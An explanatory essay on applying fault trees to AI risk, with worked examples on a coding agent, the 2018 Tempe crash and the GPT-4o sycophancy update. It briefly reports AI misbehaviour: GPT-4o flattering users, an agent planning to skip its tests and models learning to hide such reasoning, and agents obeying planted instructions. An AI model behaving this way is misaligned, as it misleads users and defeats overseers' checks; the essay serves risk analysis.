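# Using fault trees to estimate the risk of an AI system before release

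## What a fault tree is and how it gives a probability

A fault tree is a diagram that breaks one unwanted outcome down into the combinations of events that could cause it. The outcome is at the top, with its causes below it and their causes below them, down to events simple enough for the analyst to assign each a probability. The analyst then uses two rules of probability to calculate the probability of the outcome from the probabilities of those events. Engineers in the missile, nuclear and aerospace industries have used fault trees since the 1960s, both to explain accidents and to estimate the chance of accidents that have not happened.

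Interest in using fault trees for AI is recent. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, include them among the classical techniques they would adapt to advanced AI. The method is attractive because a developer cannot wait for a system to fail before deciding whether to release it, but may well have records of other systems that failed. How far those records apply to the new system is hard to judge and depends on what goes into the fault tree.

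### Origins

Bell Laboratories devised fault tree analysis for the US Air Force, which wanted to evaluate the launch control system of its Minuteman intercontinental missile. Ericson (1999) credits H. Watson of Bell, working with A. Mearns, and dates the work to around 1961; Boeing, which later applied the technique to Minuteman, gives 1962. The Minuteman analysis needed only three trees: one for an inadvertent programmed launch, one for an accidental ignition of the motor and one for a faulty launch. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, a NASA manual (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), uses the case to show why it helps to start from failure. People can disagree about whether an aircraft that flies fast but carries less than planned is a success, but they agree that a crash is a failure.

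Early in the Apollo programme, a calculation of the chance of getting astronauts to the Moon and safely back gave such a low figure that NASA avoided quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident of 1986.

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. Whatever the accuracy of its figures, the study showed that analysts could split a failure as complicated as a reactor accident into observable events, assign a probability to each and combine the probabilities. The Commission began teaching the technique to its staff and contractors that same year, and the course text became the 1981 *Fault Tree Handbook*, which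 NASA later updated for its own engineers. Both the Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration now require fault trees, according to *PFL* (Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, 2023).

### Events, gates and barriers

The top event is the unwanted outcome at the head of the tree. Its definition must be precise enough that two people looking at the same incident would agree on whether the event had occurred. Stamatelatos and colleagues advise analysts to start by defining success. For example, if a cooling system works as long as two of its three pumps start and run for 12 hours, the top event is that two pumps fail to start or fail to keep running for 12 hours. Stamatelatos and colleagues have found that analysts get the top event wrong surprisingly often, usually because they did not check the definition with the person making the decision.

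A basic event is an event at the bottom of the tree that the analyst assigns a probability and does not break down further. Where to stop is a matter of judgement. The usual advice is to go down to the level with the best failure data, and further only if a decision depends on the detail or if two events might depend on each other. Some events stay undeveloped because nobody has the information to break them down. The standard notation marks these with a diamond instead of a circle, so that readers can tell a gap in knowledge from a well-understood component.

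Gates are the logical links between events, from the basic events up to the top event. The event above an OR gate occurs if at least one of the gate's inputs occurs, and the event above an AND gate occurs only if all of them do. For example, a valve may be closed when it should be open because of hardware failure, human error or a test in progress. Any one of these is enough, so an OR gate joins them. A spacecraft circuit fed by two fuel cells and a battery loses all power only if all three fail, so an AND gate joins the three failures. When checking a tree, it helps to know that the inputs to an OR gate are more specific versions of the event above it (a valve closed by human error is still a closed valve), whereas the inputs to an AND gate are separate conditions that produce the event above only in combination.

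A barrier is a safeguard meant to stop a chain of events, such as human approval or a backup. The tree includes the barrier's failure as another input to an AND gate, because the harm occurs only if the dangerous action happens and the barrier fails.

The analyst builds the tree downwards in the smallest possible steps, which Stamatelatos and colleagues call thinking "myopically". Their example is a tap that gives no water. The immediate cause is either that the tap is blocked or that no water reaches it. If no water reaches the tap, either the pipe is blocked or no water reaches the pipe, and so on back to the water company, which may have shut off the supply. An analyst who skips steps, for example by going straight to the water company, tends to leave out branches of the tree.

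A fault tree covers a single top event and only the causes of it that the analyst judged realistic, so it doesn't show everything that could go wrong. It also treats each event as either happening or not happening. A valve that opens halfway, or an AI system that does a task somewhat badly, can be included only after someone has decided what counts as failure.

### The arithmetic of the gates

A fault tree is useful even without numbers. When it includes probabilities, most of the calculation uses two formulas. As given here, both assume that the inputs are independent, meaning that the occurrence of one doesn't change the probability of the other.

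For an AND gate with inputs A and B, the probabilities multiply:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

For an OR gate they add, less a correction:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

The correction is there because plain addition counts the cases in which both events occur twice. When the probabilities are small, it hardly matters. Two events with a chance of 5% each give 9.75% by the full formula and 10% by addition. Analysts therefore often drop the last term and simply add, which they call the rare-event approximation:

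P(A or B) ≈ P(A) + P(B)

Adding the probabilities works well while they stay below about 0.1. Above that, the sum becomes noticeably too high. For example, two independent events at 50% each add up to 100%, but the probability that at least one happens is 75%. Any error is on the cautious side, because the sum is never lower than the exact value, even if the inputs are not independent.

The AND gate offers no such protection. Without independence, the correct formula is

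P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

where the last term is a conditional probability, the probability of B once A has occurred. If two safeguards each fail one time in a hundred, simple multiplication puts the chance of losing both at one in 10,000. If the second always fails whenever the first does, the real chance is one in a hundred, and the tree has understated the risk a hundredfold. Most of the impressively small numbers in risk analysis come out of AND gates, so this is the assumption to look at first.

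### An invented example: the coding agent and the lost data

The following tree and all its figures are invented. A company uses a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code largely on its own. The agent works on software connected to the company's production data, the live records the business depends on. The top event is that the agent deletes production data that nobody can restore.

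```
Agent deletes production data that nobody can restore
└─ AND
   ├─ Agent issues a destructive command
   │  └─ OR
   │     ├─ Agent misreads the task               5 in 10,000
   │     └─ Agent follows a planted instruction   1 in 10,000
   ├─ Human approval fails                        1 in 10
   └─ Backup fails                                1 in 50
```

A planted instruction is text that an outsider has hidden in something the agent reads, such as a web page or a file, hoping the agent will obey it. The first two figures are probabilities per task and cover only misreadings and planted instructions that end in a destructive command. The figures for the two barriers are conditional probabilities. A person who sees a destructive command approves it one time in ten, and the backup fails one time in fifty when the data is gone.

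The OR gate comes first:

0.0005 + 0.0001 = 0.0006

(With the correction term it would be 0.00059995, a difference that no one could ever measure.) Then the AND gate:

0.0006 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0000012

The result is 1.2 irrecoverable losses per million tasks. Taken alone, that sounds negligible. Whether it is negligible depends on the exposure, the number of tasks, hours or users over which the failure could occur. At 100,000 tasks a month, the company should expect 0.12 losses a month, or one in a little over eight months. The chance of at least one loss in a given month is

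1 − (1 − 0.0000012)^100,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.12) ≈ 0.11

or about 11%. This comes out slightly below 0.12 because an expected number counts a month with two losses twice, while a probability counts it once. Over a year the two drift well apart: 1.44 expected losses, and a chance of about 76% that there is at least one.

Reliability engineers use the same formula for hardware, with a failure rate per hour instead of per task. They justify it by assuming that the rate is constant, which means that components neither wear out nor suffer from early defects. For the coding agent, the corresponding assumptions are that the last task of the month is as risky as the first, and that misreading one task does not make the agent more likely to misread the next. The second assumption may not hold, because an agent that misreads a certain kind of request will probably misread it again, and requests of the same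 kind tend to arrive together.

Using a single probability of human approval for both branches of the OR gate also assumes that a reviewer is equally likely to catch a misreading and a command that an attacker wrote to look harmless. An analyst who doubted this would split the approval event in two and give each branch its own probability.

### Minimal cut sets

A cut set is any collection of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any one event makes the rest insufficient. The coding-agent tree has two minimal cut sets.

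- The agent misreads the task, human approval fails and the backup fails. Probability: 0.0005 × 0.1 × 0.02, or 1 in a million.
- The agent follows a planted instruction, human approval fails and the backup fails. Probability: 0.0001 × 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.2 in a million.

All four basic events together would also destroy the data, but that combination is not minimal, because one of the agent's two errors is redundant. Adding up the probabilities of the minimal cut sets gives 1.2 in a million again, because the list is the tree rewritten, in the same way that a × (b + c) can be rewritten as a × b + a × c. Most fault tree software calculates the probability of the top event like this, by multiplying the probabilities within each minimal cut set and adding the results. Some large trees have more than a million minimal cut sets, and the software then discards those whose probability falls below a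 cutoff such as one in a trillion.

Engineers can learn much from minimal cut sets without knowing any probabilities. If a set contains only one event, that event alone is enough to cause the loss, and engineers usually fix such events first. The coding-agent tree has no single-event sets, since each of its two sets contains three events. But both sets include the failure of human approval and the failure of the backup, so anything that weakens either barrier weakens the defence against both misreadings and planted instructions.

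With probabilities, the analyst can also rank the events. One common measure is how far the risk would fall if an event could never occur. Without any misreadings, the coding agent's risk would drop from 1.2 to 0.2 in a million, while a perfect defence against planted instructions would only lower it to 1 in a million. Another measure is how far the risk would rise if the event were certain. If reviewers approved everything, the risk would rise tenfold, to 12 in a million. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that often only 10% to 20% of the basic events in a tree contribute significantly to the result, and they rate such rankings as highly as the top event probability. For a developer with a limited budget for safeguards, I expect the ranking to hold up better than the probability, since errors that affect all the figures alike can leave the ranking unchanged.

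### Looking back and looking ahead

Fault trees can be retrospective or prospective. Investigators build a retrospective tree after a failure to explain it. This is a form of root-cause analysis, which traces a failure back to the conditions that produced it. Analysts build a prospective tree before release to estimate what could happen. Stamatelatos and colleagues call these two uses diagnostic and proactive, respectively. In both, the reasoning is deductive and runs backwards from a failure to its possible causes.

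In a retrospective tree the top event has already happened, so its probability no longer needs estimating. The investigator instead tries to find out which minimal cut set occurred, using the evidence to rule out branches. If the coding agent had destroyed the data, a misreading would be five times as likely as a planted instruction under the invented figures, and the agent's logs might then show which had happened.

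A prospective tree has no such evidence to rule out branches, so analysts must keep even those that no past failure has followed and find a probability for each basic event. For a design with no record of its own, Stamatelatos and colleagues suggest using data from earlier or similar equipment to set a range. This is transfer, the use of a structure or a probability learned from one system to estimate the risk of another. Transfer is easier for valves than for language models. Classical risk assessment assumes that analysts can specify most failure modes in advance. Jackson and colleagues consider this assumption a poor fit for AI systems that work in open-ended environments, make decisions opaquely and can fail in ways that hide the error.

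Several related methods appear alongside fault trees in the literature on AI risk:

- An event tree starts from one initiating event and branches forward, according to whether each safeguard works or fails, to the possible outcomes.
- A bow-tie diagram joins a fault tree and an event tree at a central event, with causes on the left, consequences on the right and barriers on both sides.
- Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) takes components or functions one at a time and lists how each could fail and what would follow.
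- A Bayesian network is a graph of events linked by conditional probabilities, which analysts can update as new evidence arrives.
- Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats a system as a set of nested control loops and searches for unsafe control actions, including those that occur when no component has failed.

Fault trees keep the analysis focused on the harm that matters. They work best together with forward-looking methods such as event trees, which help catch scenarios that nobody had thought to put at the top of a fault tree.

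These methods only inform the decision. In *Fault Tree Handbook*, Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) define system analysis as a way of gathering information for a given decision in time for it, and they insist that the analyst first set the system's boundaries, including the period covered. For the coding agent, those boundaries include the databases it can reach, the people who approve its commands and the number of tasks it will run. If any of these changes, the estimate of 1.2 in a million may no longer apply. Even if they all stay the same, extending the period from a month to a year raises the probability from 11% to 76%. A probability for "the model" in general would therefore be of little help to the people deciding on its release, who need to know how likely the harm is in a particular use over a particular period.

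## Reconstructing a past AI failure as a fault tree

An investigator's progress on a retrospective fault tree depends on who holds the evidence. After an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, an independent agency obtained second-by-second data from the car. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model overly flattering, and nearly everything the public learned about the causes came from the company itself.

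### The procedure

Reconstructing a failure takes six steps. Their order matters because an investigator who draws the gates before establishing the timeline tends to look for evidence that fits the gates.

1. Fix the top event, including what would have counted as avoiding it. "The car hit a pedestrian" and "the car killed a pedestrian" need different trees, because braking that only slows the car may prevent a death without preventing a collision.
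2. Set the timeline. Put the recorded events in order, with times, and rely on logs, video and documents before anyone's memory.
3. Ask what was necessary. Work down from the top event and ask of each candidate cause whether the event above would have happened without it. If it would, either the candidate does not belong in the tree or something else was enough by itself.
4. Choose the gates. Conditions that had to hold together go under an AND gate. Rival explanations go under an OR gate, and the investigator strikes out those that the evidence excludes. An OR gate that still has several live inputs at the end marks an open question.
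5. Decide where to stop. Keep going down while the evidence lasts and while the next event is something that somebody could have changed.
6. Mark each event as established, inferred or unknown. An established event appears in a record. An inferred event is the best explanation of the records, and an unknown one is compatible with them but has little else in its favour.

The mark covers only whether the event happened. Any claim about whether the failure would have occurred without the event is separate, and is almost always an inference because nobody observed that course of events.

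### The collision in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An experimental driving system developed by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was controlling the car, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). In the fault tree, the top event is that a test vehicle under automated control strikes and kills a pedestrian.

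The car's sensor data and a camera facing the operator give the timeline.

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian; system classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between "other" (an unknown object) and vehicle | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classification changes to bicycle | Still looking down |
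| 1.5 | Classification returns to "other", partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Classification returns to bicycle, now fully in the car's path; system holds off braking for one second | Still looking down |
| 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Alarm sounds; system plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Takes the steering wheel |
| 0 | Impact at 39 mph | |

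The system detected the pedestrian in good time but failed to predict where she was going. It predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, and it discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. After each change it treated her as stationary until it gathered new positions, and then usually predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane like a car. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

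Uber had added the one-second delay in braking because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, although the system did not alert the operator when it began. The delay fails the test of necessity because the car would still have hit the pedestrian without it. Uber also limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase to 5 metres per second cubed. At that rate, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach the braking limit, and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact when the delay began.

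There is a stronger case for including the limits themselves in the tree. Tempe police found that the car could decelerate at 0.92 g on that road. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds gives a stopping distance of about 21 metres, with about 22 metres left before the impact. Without the limits, immediate full braking might just have stopped the car in time, and would certainly have made any impact much slower.

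```
Test vehicle under automated control strikes and kills a pedestrian
└─ AND
   ├─ Pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk                established
   ├─ Driving system does not avoid her
   │  └─ AND
   │     ├─ System predicts a collision only 1.2 s ahead
   │     │  └─ AND
   │     │     ├─ Its classification of her keeps changing    established
   │     │     └─ Each change erases her earlier positions    established
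   │     └─ Braking limits rule out a stop in that time       established
   ├─ Operator does not take over in time
   │  └─ AND
   │     ├─ Operator looks away from the road                 established
   │     └─ No second operator is in the car                  established
   └─ Volvo's own emergency braking does not act
      └─ Volvo's system turns off when Uber's is on           established
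```

Every basic event in this tree appears in a log, a video or a company record. The claims that each event was necessary for the crash are weaker, and they vary in strength. The NTSB judged that an attentive operator would "likely" have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. To test the emergency braking, Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. But Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and the car was travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the system's limit for dealing with pedestrians. No simulation can test whether a second operator would have prevented the crash, because no one knows what that person would have noticed.

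The event "operator looks away from the road" shows how an investigator lists possible causes under an OR gate and then removes those the evidence rules out. The operator told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been attending to the tablet that displayed the driving system's status. The tablet's log shows no interaction for the last 19 minutes, while her phone records show that she was streaming a television programme. The camera did not show where the phone would have been, so "operator watches her phone" is an inference, though a strong one. The NTSB also excluded fatigue, drugs, inexperience and a mechanical fault in the car. The evidence for excluding drugs was weaker than for the others, because nobody took a blood sample and the NTSB relied on a police specialist's examination at the scene.

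The causes lower in the tree concern how Uber supervised its operators. Uber had gone from two operators per car to one. It could review video of its operators but rarely did, and it had no effective remedy for automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a system that usually works. The switch to one operator fits the tree as an event. Rare video reviews fit less well, because an AND gate takes only necessary conditions. Lax oversight made the operator more likely to look at her phone, but she could have done so under stricter oversight too. The analyst can record such a condition as a note on the event it influences, and in a prospective tree it would raise that event's conditional probability. (Advocates of STPA take this awkwardness as a reason to prefer their method.) The NTSB traced the causes further, to Uber's safety culture and Arizona's weak supervision of testing.

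### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong. The model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI changed the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation) late on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

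OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company was revising how it collected and used feedback. A forum copy preserves its diagnosis that OpenAI had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a longer and more complicated account. The update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. Together they may have made the model sycophantic by weakening the main reward signal, the score that steers the model's behaviour during training and had been keeping sycophancy in check.

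Neither account documents an injury to a particular user, so the top event has to be the release. Sycophancy is a matter of degree, so the definition also needs a threshold. A workable definition is "an update reaches ChatGPT users and makes the model noticeably more sycophantic than the version it replaces."

```
Update that makes GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic reaches users
└─ AND
   ├─ Updated model is more sycophantic
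   │  └─ OR
   │     ├─ Combined training changes shift its behaviour     inferred
   │     └─ System prompt shifts its behaviour                unknown
   ├─ Formal tests do not reveal the change
   │  └─ AND
   │     ├─ No pre-release evaluation measures sycophancy     established
   │     └─ Trial users respond well to the update            established
   └─ OpenAI launches despite some testers' unease            established
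```

The tree includes the system prompt because of a remark by Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes him as saying that the update "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects". OpenAI does not list this among the causes in its longer account, but it does say there that the new system prompt on Sunday night removed much of the harm. That would make sense if the old prompt had been at fault, but equally if the fault lay in the training and the new prompt merely compensated for it. OpenAI could settle the question with tests that outsiders cannot run. It could run the updated model with the old and new prompts, and repeat the training with one change left out at a time.

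In the training branch, if several small changes add up until the model's behaviour becomes unacceptable, there may be no single change that is necessary or sufficient, so neither an AND gate nor an OR gate describes them properly. It is more honest to leave "combined training changes" as one undeveloped event than to split it into three, which would suggest more precision than the analysis has.

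The evidence is stronger for the events below the tests. OpenAI admits that none of its deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy, even though its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new model, gave favourable results. Some of the expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they worried mainly about tone and style, and none of them named sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers rather than the testers' impressions.

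The A/B test was a weaker barrier than it appears. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, and it used the same kind of rating to judge the A/B test. If users like flattery, both the training and the test will favour it. The test might well have caught a model that had become rude or slow, but its conditional probability of failure was high for this fault.

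"Established" also means less here than in the Tempe tree. The NTSB examined the car and the recordings, and compared Uber's data with data from the car's own modules. For GPT-4o, the record consists of statements by OpenAI, which made the mistake. Its admission that it had no test for sycophancy is credible, since it had little to gain from inventing this. Its explanation of the training fault deserves more caution, and OpenAI calls it an early assessment.

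### What evidence an AI case needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what an investigator would need to see. Its framework has three kinds of factor and draws on the study of human error in aviation, where investigators trace an accident from the pilot's mistake back through working conditions and supervision to the organisation.

- System factors belong to the agent wherever it runs: training data, learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools. GPT-4o's sycophancy is one of their examples.
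- Contextual factors belong to the particular use, such as an ambiguous request, a tool with excessive permissions or a web page containing hidden instructions.
- Cognitive errors are failures in what the agent observed, understood, decided or did. They come last in the chain, and the system and the context help to produce them.

One incident can involve all of these. Suppose an agent obeys an instruction hidden in a web page and sends a user's private data to a stranger. The page is a contextual factor, and the developer's failure to filter incoming text is a system factor. Including both in the tree is useful because different people can fix them. The categories overlap, and Ezell and colleagues would let an analyst classify a badly specified reward as either a system or a contextual factor, depending on which helps in finding a remedy.

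To test hypotheses about these factors, an investigator needs logs of the agent's activity, access to the system and its documentation, and information about the tools the agent used. In the coding-agent example, the investigator would need the text the agent had read beforehand and, if possible, its chain of thought (the reasoning that many models write out before they act) to distinguish a misreading from a planted instruction. The investigator would also need to know what the reviewer saw on screen when approving the command, and whether anyone had ever tried restoring from the backup.

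In one evaluation that Ezell and colleagues cite, an OpenAI agent's chain of thought revealed its plan to skip the tests it was supposed to pass. But the same research found that penalising a model for such thoughts in training can teach it to hide them while it continues to cheat. An investigator should therefore ask how the developer trained the model before treating a chain of thought with no sign of misbehaviour as proof that a branch did not occur.

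Most public incident databases contain none of this, because reporting is voluntary and developers consider the material sensitive. Regulation did not make up for this when Ezell and colleagues wrote. Under the third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers would report the chain of events and a root-cause analysis after a serious incident, but the draft did not explain how to do the analysis or what evidence to base it on.

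### Inferring causes from public reports

Analysts who have only press coverage of an AI failure can still make educated guesses about its causes. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) presents a procedure for doing this with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. The annotator first records the AI system's goal, such as translation or face recognition, which press reports nearly always reveal. The annotator then looks up earlier incidents involving systems with the same goal and uses them, along with general technical knowledge, to infer what kind of model was probably in use. The kind of model suggests likely technical failures, such as a change in the data since training. For every label, the annotator cites the supporting passages, explains the reasoning and marks the label "known" or "potential".

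These marks correspond roughly to "established" and "inferred" in a fault tree. Across the first 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time, 51% of the labels were "potential". The share is probably higher for causes alone, because the total includes labels for goals, which are easier to assign. If every goal was known, about 61% of the remaining labels were "potential".

The procedure gives an investigator a good list of candidate causes for an OR gate, but it is less suitable for counting how often each cause occurs. An annotator who sees that earlier translation failures were given a certain label is more likely to apply it again, so one early guess can turn into an apparent pattern. The labels are also purely technical, so for Tempe they would cover the unstable classification but miss the switch to a single operator.

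Annotating each incident this way takes an expert's time, so several people have turned to language models. In *Root Cause Analysis of AI Safety Incidents*, Mylius (2024) proposed and demonstrated using language models to read incident reports and infer possible causes. Mylius claimed that, with due regard for its shortcomings, the approach could extract causes from far more incidents than people could analyse by hand. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) ran a language model over the whole AI Incident Database to classify incidents by type of risk and severity of harm. MIT's *Incident view* now lists possible causes, identified by a model, for each incident.

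MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a check on the classifications. Two reviewers with a background in AI research independently classified each incident in the test from the raw reports and then settled their disagreements, and the project compared eight language models against the result. This is a sound test of whether a model reads a report as a careful person would, but it cannot show whether the cause is right, because the reviewers relied on the same press reports and were told to ignore anything else they knew. A more demanding test would give a model only the early news coverage of an accident like the one in Tempe and compare its tree with the one that investigators later built from the logs. Until someone does this on a good number of cases, analysts should mark any cause that a language model suggests as unknown in the tree, and upgrade it only when a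 person finds support for it in the record.

### Which events count as causes

A finished tree may contain events that occurred but had nothing to do with the failure. Minimal cut sets do not identify these events, because they describe the ways the top event could happen. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) addresses this problem using Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of what it means for one event to have caused another on a particular occasion.

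The example is the "fish doorbell" in Utrecht. An underwater camera shows migrating fish waiting at a lock. Members of the public watching online can ring a bell to alert the lock operator, who can also watch the camera. The lock fails to open if the electricity fails, or if the public and the operator both fail to act. The minimal cut sets are therefore the electricity failure alone and the combined failure of the public and the operator.

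Now suppose that one day the electricity fails and the public misses the fish, but the operator is alert. The lock stays shut because of the electricity failure. The public's failure belongs to a minimal cut set, but the operator did not fail, so that set was incomplete and the public's failure did not cause the lock to stay shut.

Caltais and colleagues turn this into a rule. If no event in the tree feeds more than one gate, a basic event is an actual cause exactly when it belongs to a minimal cut set whose events all occurred. If some events feed several gates, the basic events in such a set are still actual causes, but other events may be too. The rule holds for the "original" and "updated" definitions of actual cause, the first two of Halpern and Pearl's three.

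Their "modified" definition looks for a smallest set of events that one would have to undo to prevent the failure, leaving the other basic events as they were. If the electricity, the public and the operator all fail, undoing only one of these failures does not open the lock. Under the modified definition, one cause is the failure of both the electricity and the public, and the other is the failure of both the electricity and the operator. Under the original and updated definitions, each of the three failures is a cause by itself.

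The difference matters when a system fails for more than one sufficient reason. Suppose GPT-4o's training and its system prompt were each enough to make it sycophantic. Asking "would it have happened without this?" would then identify neither as a cause, because the other would have produced the same behaviour. Under the original and updated definitions, each is a cause, and under the modified definition, the two together are a cause. Under all three definitions, OpenAI would have to fix both.

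The Tempe tree has only AND gates, so it has a single minimal cut set, and all the events in it occurred. Each is therefore an actual cause under all three definitions. If the tree is right, its logic gives no reason to rank the operator's inattention above Uber's braking limits or the inactive Volvo system. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's shortcomings as contributing factors, but that ranking is a judgement about responsibility or prevention, which a fault tree cannot provide.

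Which events count as causes can also depend on how the analyst draws the tree. The analyst can redraw the fish doorbell tree so that the electricity failure feeds two gates, without changing the minimal cut sets. Under the original definition, the public's failure then becomes a cause on the day when the operator was alert. Caltais and colleagues defend this result by arguing that the events in the middle of a tree are real and may occur for reasons the analyst has missed. An investigator should identify the causes using a tree that follows the system's actual structure, before any software simplifies it.

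### Convenient culprits and hindsight

*Hazardous states and accidents*, an essay on reliable design, calls root-cause analysis "a crap technique for learning from failure". It distinguishes an accident from a hazardous state, in which a system will have an accident if conditions become unfavourable. A system can stay in a hazardous state for a long time without any loss. Investigators who start from the loss may therefore focus too much on the last event before it, and stop when they find a person who made a mistake.

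The Tempe record supports this distinction. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, the operator looked down for 26.5 seconds straight, and nothing happened. The car had the same software and the same lone operator both times, but at the time of the crash someone was crossing the road.

A fault tree helps keep an investigation from stopping at the person at fault, because an investigator who draws an AND gate has to include the other necessary conditions. The NTSB listed the operator first in its statement of probable cause, but it addressed all six of its recommendations to organisations, including Uber, the state of Arizona and the federal road safety agency. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in the car, monitored operators' attention in real time, left Volvo's emergency braking on and changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when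 the classification changed. These measures act on different events in the same minimal cut set, so any one of them might have saved the pedestrian. An investigation that ended with the operator would have led to a dismissal and perhaps a stricter rule about phones.

Hindsight is harder to guard against. OpenAI wrote that its testers' impressions "were hinting at something important" and that launching was "the wrong call". It may well have been, but OpenAI wrote this after it knew the outcome, when a vague sense that a model feels slightly off is easier to take seriously. An investigator can reduce the distortion by dating each piece of information and judging each decision on what people knew when they made it. That still doesn't settle how much weight the testers' unease deserved, which depends on how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out to be harmless. OpenAI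 had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year and does not say how testers reacted to the others. Without those cases, the tree can show that OpenAI overrode a warning but can't show how reliable the warning was.

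## What probabilities past failures can and cannot supply

Most records of failure, like OpenAI's account of its testers' unease, leave out the cases in which nothing went wrong. An analyst can use them to work out how often a cause was present when something went wrong, but not how often something goes wrong when the cause is present, which is what a release decision depends on.

### Reversing a conditional probability

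These two probabilities can differ greatly. In the invented coding-agent tree, the agent permanently destroys data only if the backup fails, so the backup has failed in 100% of losses. But if the backup is down, the probability that a given task ends in a loss is 0.0006 × 0.1, or 6 in 100,000.

Bayes' theorem links the two. With C for the cause and F for the failure:

P(F given C) = P(C given F) × P(F) / P(C)

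A collection of failures supplies only P(C given F). The analyst has to find the other two quantities elsewhere:

- P(F) is the overall failure rate, the number of failures divided by the exposure. A hundred failures in a million tasks and a hundred in a billion tasks look identical in a list of failures.
- P(C) is how common the cause is across all tasks. Because failures are rare, this is almost the same as how common the cause is when nothing goes wrong.

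An analyst who only wants to know how much the cause raises the risk can do without P(F). Writing the theorem once for tasks with the cause and once for tasks without it, and dividing the first by the second, makes P(F) cancel:

P(F given C) / P(F given not C) = (odds of C among failures) / (odds of C among all tasks)

The odds of C are the number of cases with the cause divided by the number without it. This version still requires P(C), the quantity people most often forget.

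### The skipped approval

Suppose a company investigated 100 incidents in which its coding agents damaged data, and found that staff had skipped the approval step in 80 of them. A manager might well conclude that skipping approval is dangerous and that enforcing the approval step would prevent most incidents.

The odds of a skipped approval among the 100 incidents are 80 to 20, or 4. If staff skip approval on half of all tasks, the odds among all tasks are 1, and skipping multiplies the risk by 4. If they skip it on 90% of tasks, the odds are 9, and skipping multiplies the risk by 4/9, or 0.44. Assuming a million tasks, the two situations compare as follows.

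| | Staff skip approval on 50% of tasks | Staff skip approval on 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks without approval | 500,000 | 900,000 |
| Incidents without approval | 80 | 80 |
| Incidents per 100,000 such tasks | 16 | 8.9 |
| Tasks with approval | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| Incidents with approval | 20 | 20 |
| Incidents per 100,000 such tasks | 4 | 20 |
| Factor for skipping | 4 | 0.44 |

If staff also skip approval on 80% of ordinary tasks, the same rate as before incidents, then the incidents are not evidence that skipping approval affects the risk of an incident.

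A factor of 0.44 would not show that skipping approval protects data, because staff may skip it mainly on tasks that could do little damage. Suppose that 100,000 of the million tasks touch production data, and that staff skip approval on 20,000 of these and 880,000 of the rest. Suppose also that the production tasks account for 40 of the 80 incidents without approval and all 20 of the incidents with it. Among production tasks, the risk is then 40 in 20,000 without approval and 20 in 80,000 with it, so skipping approval multiplies the risk by 8. The pooled factor is below 1 because it compares mostly low-risk tasks with mostly high-risk ones. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

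The fault tree will be used to judge what happens if the company changes its rules, so it must include the effect of skipping approval when the kind of task stays the same. Before adding a factor to the tree, the analyst should therefore look for anything that influences both whether staff skip approval and whether the task is dangerous, and compare only tasks that are similar in those respects.

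### Sampling the uneventful tasks

The company can find out how common the cause is without reading the logs of a million tasks, by comparing the incidents with a random sample of tasks on which nothing went wrong. This is a case-control study, with the incidents as cases and the uneventful tasks as controls. Epidemiologists use this design for rare diseases, because following a whole population until enough people fall ill would take too long.

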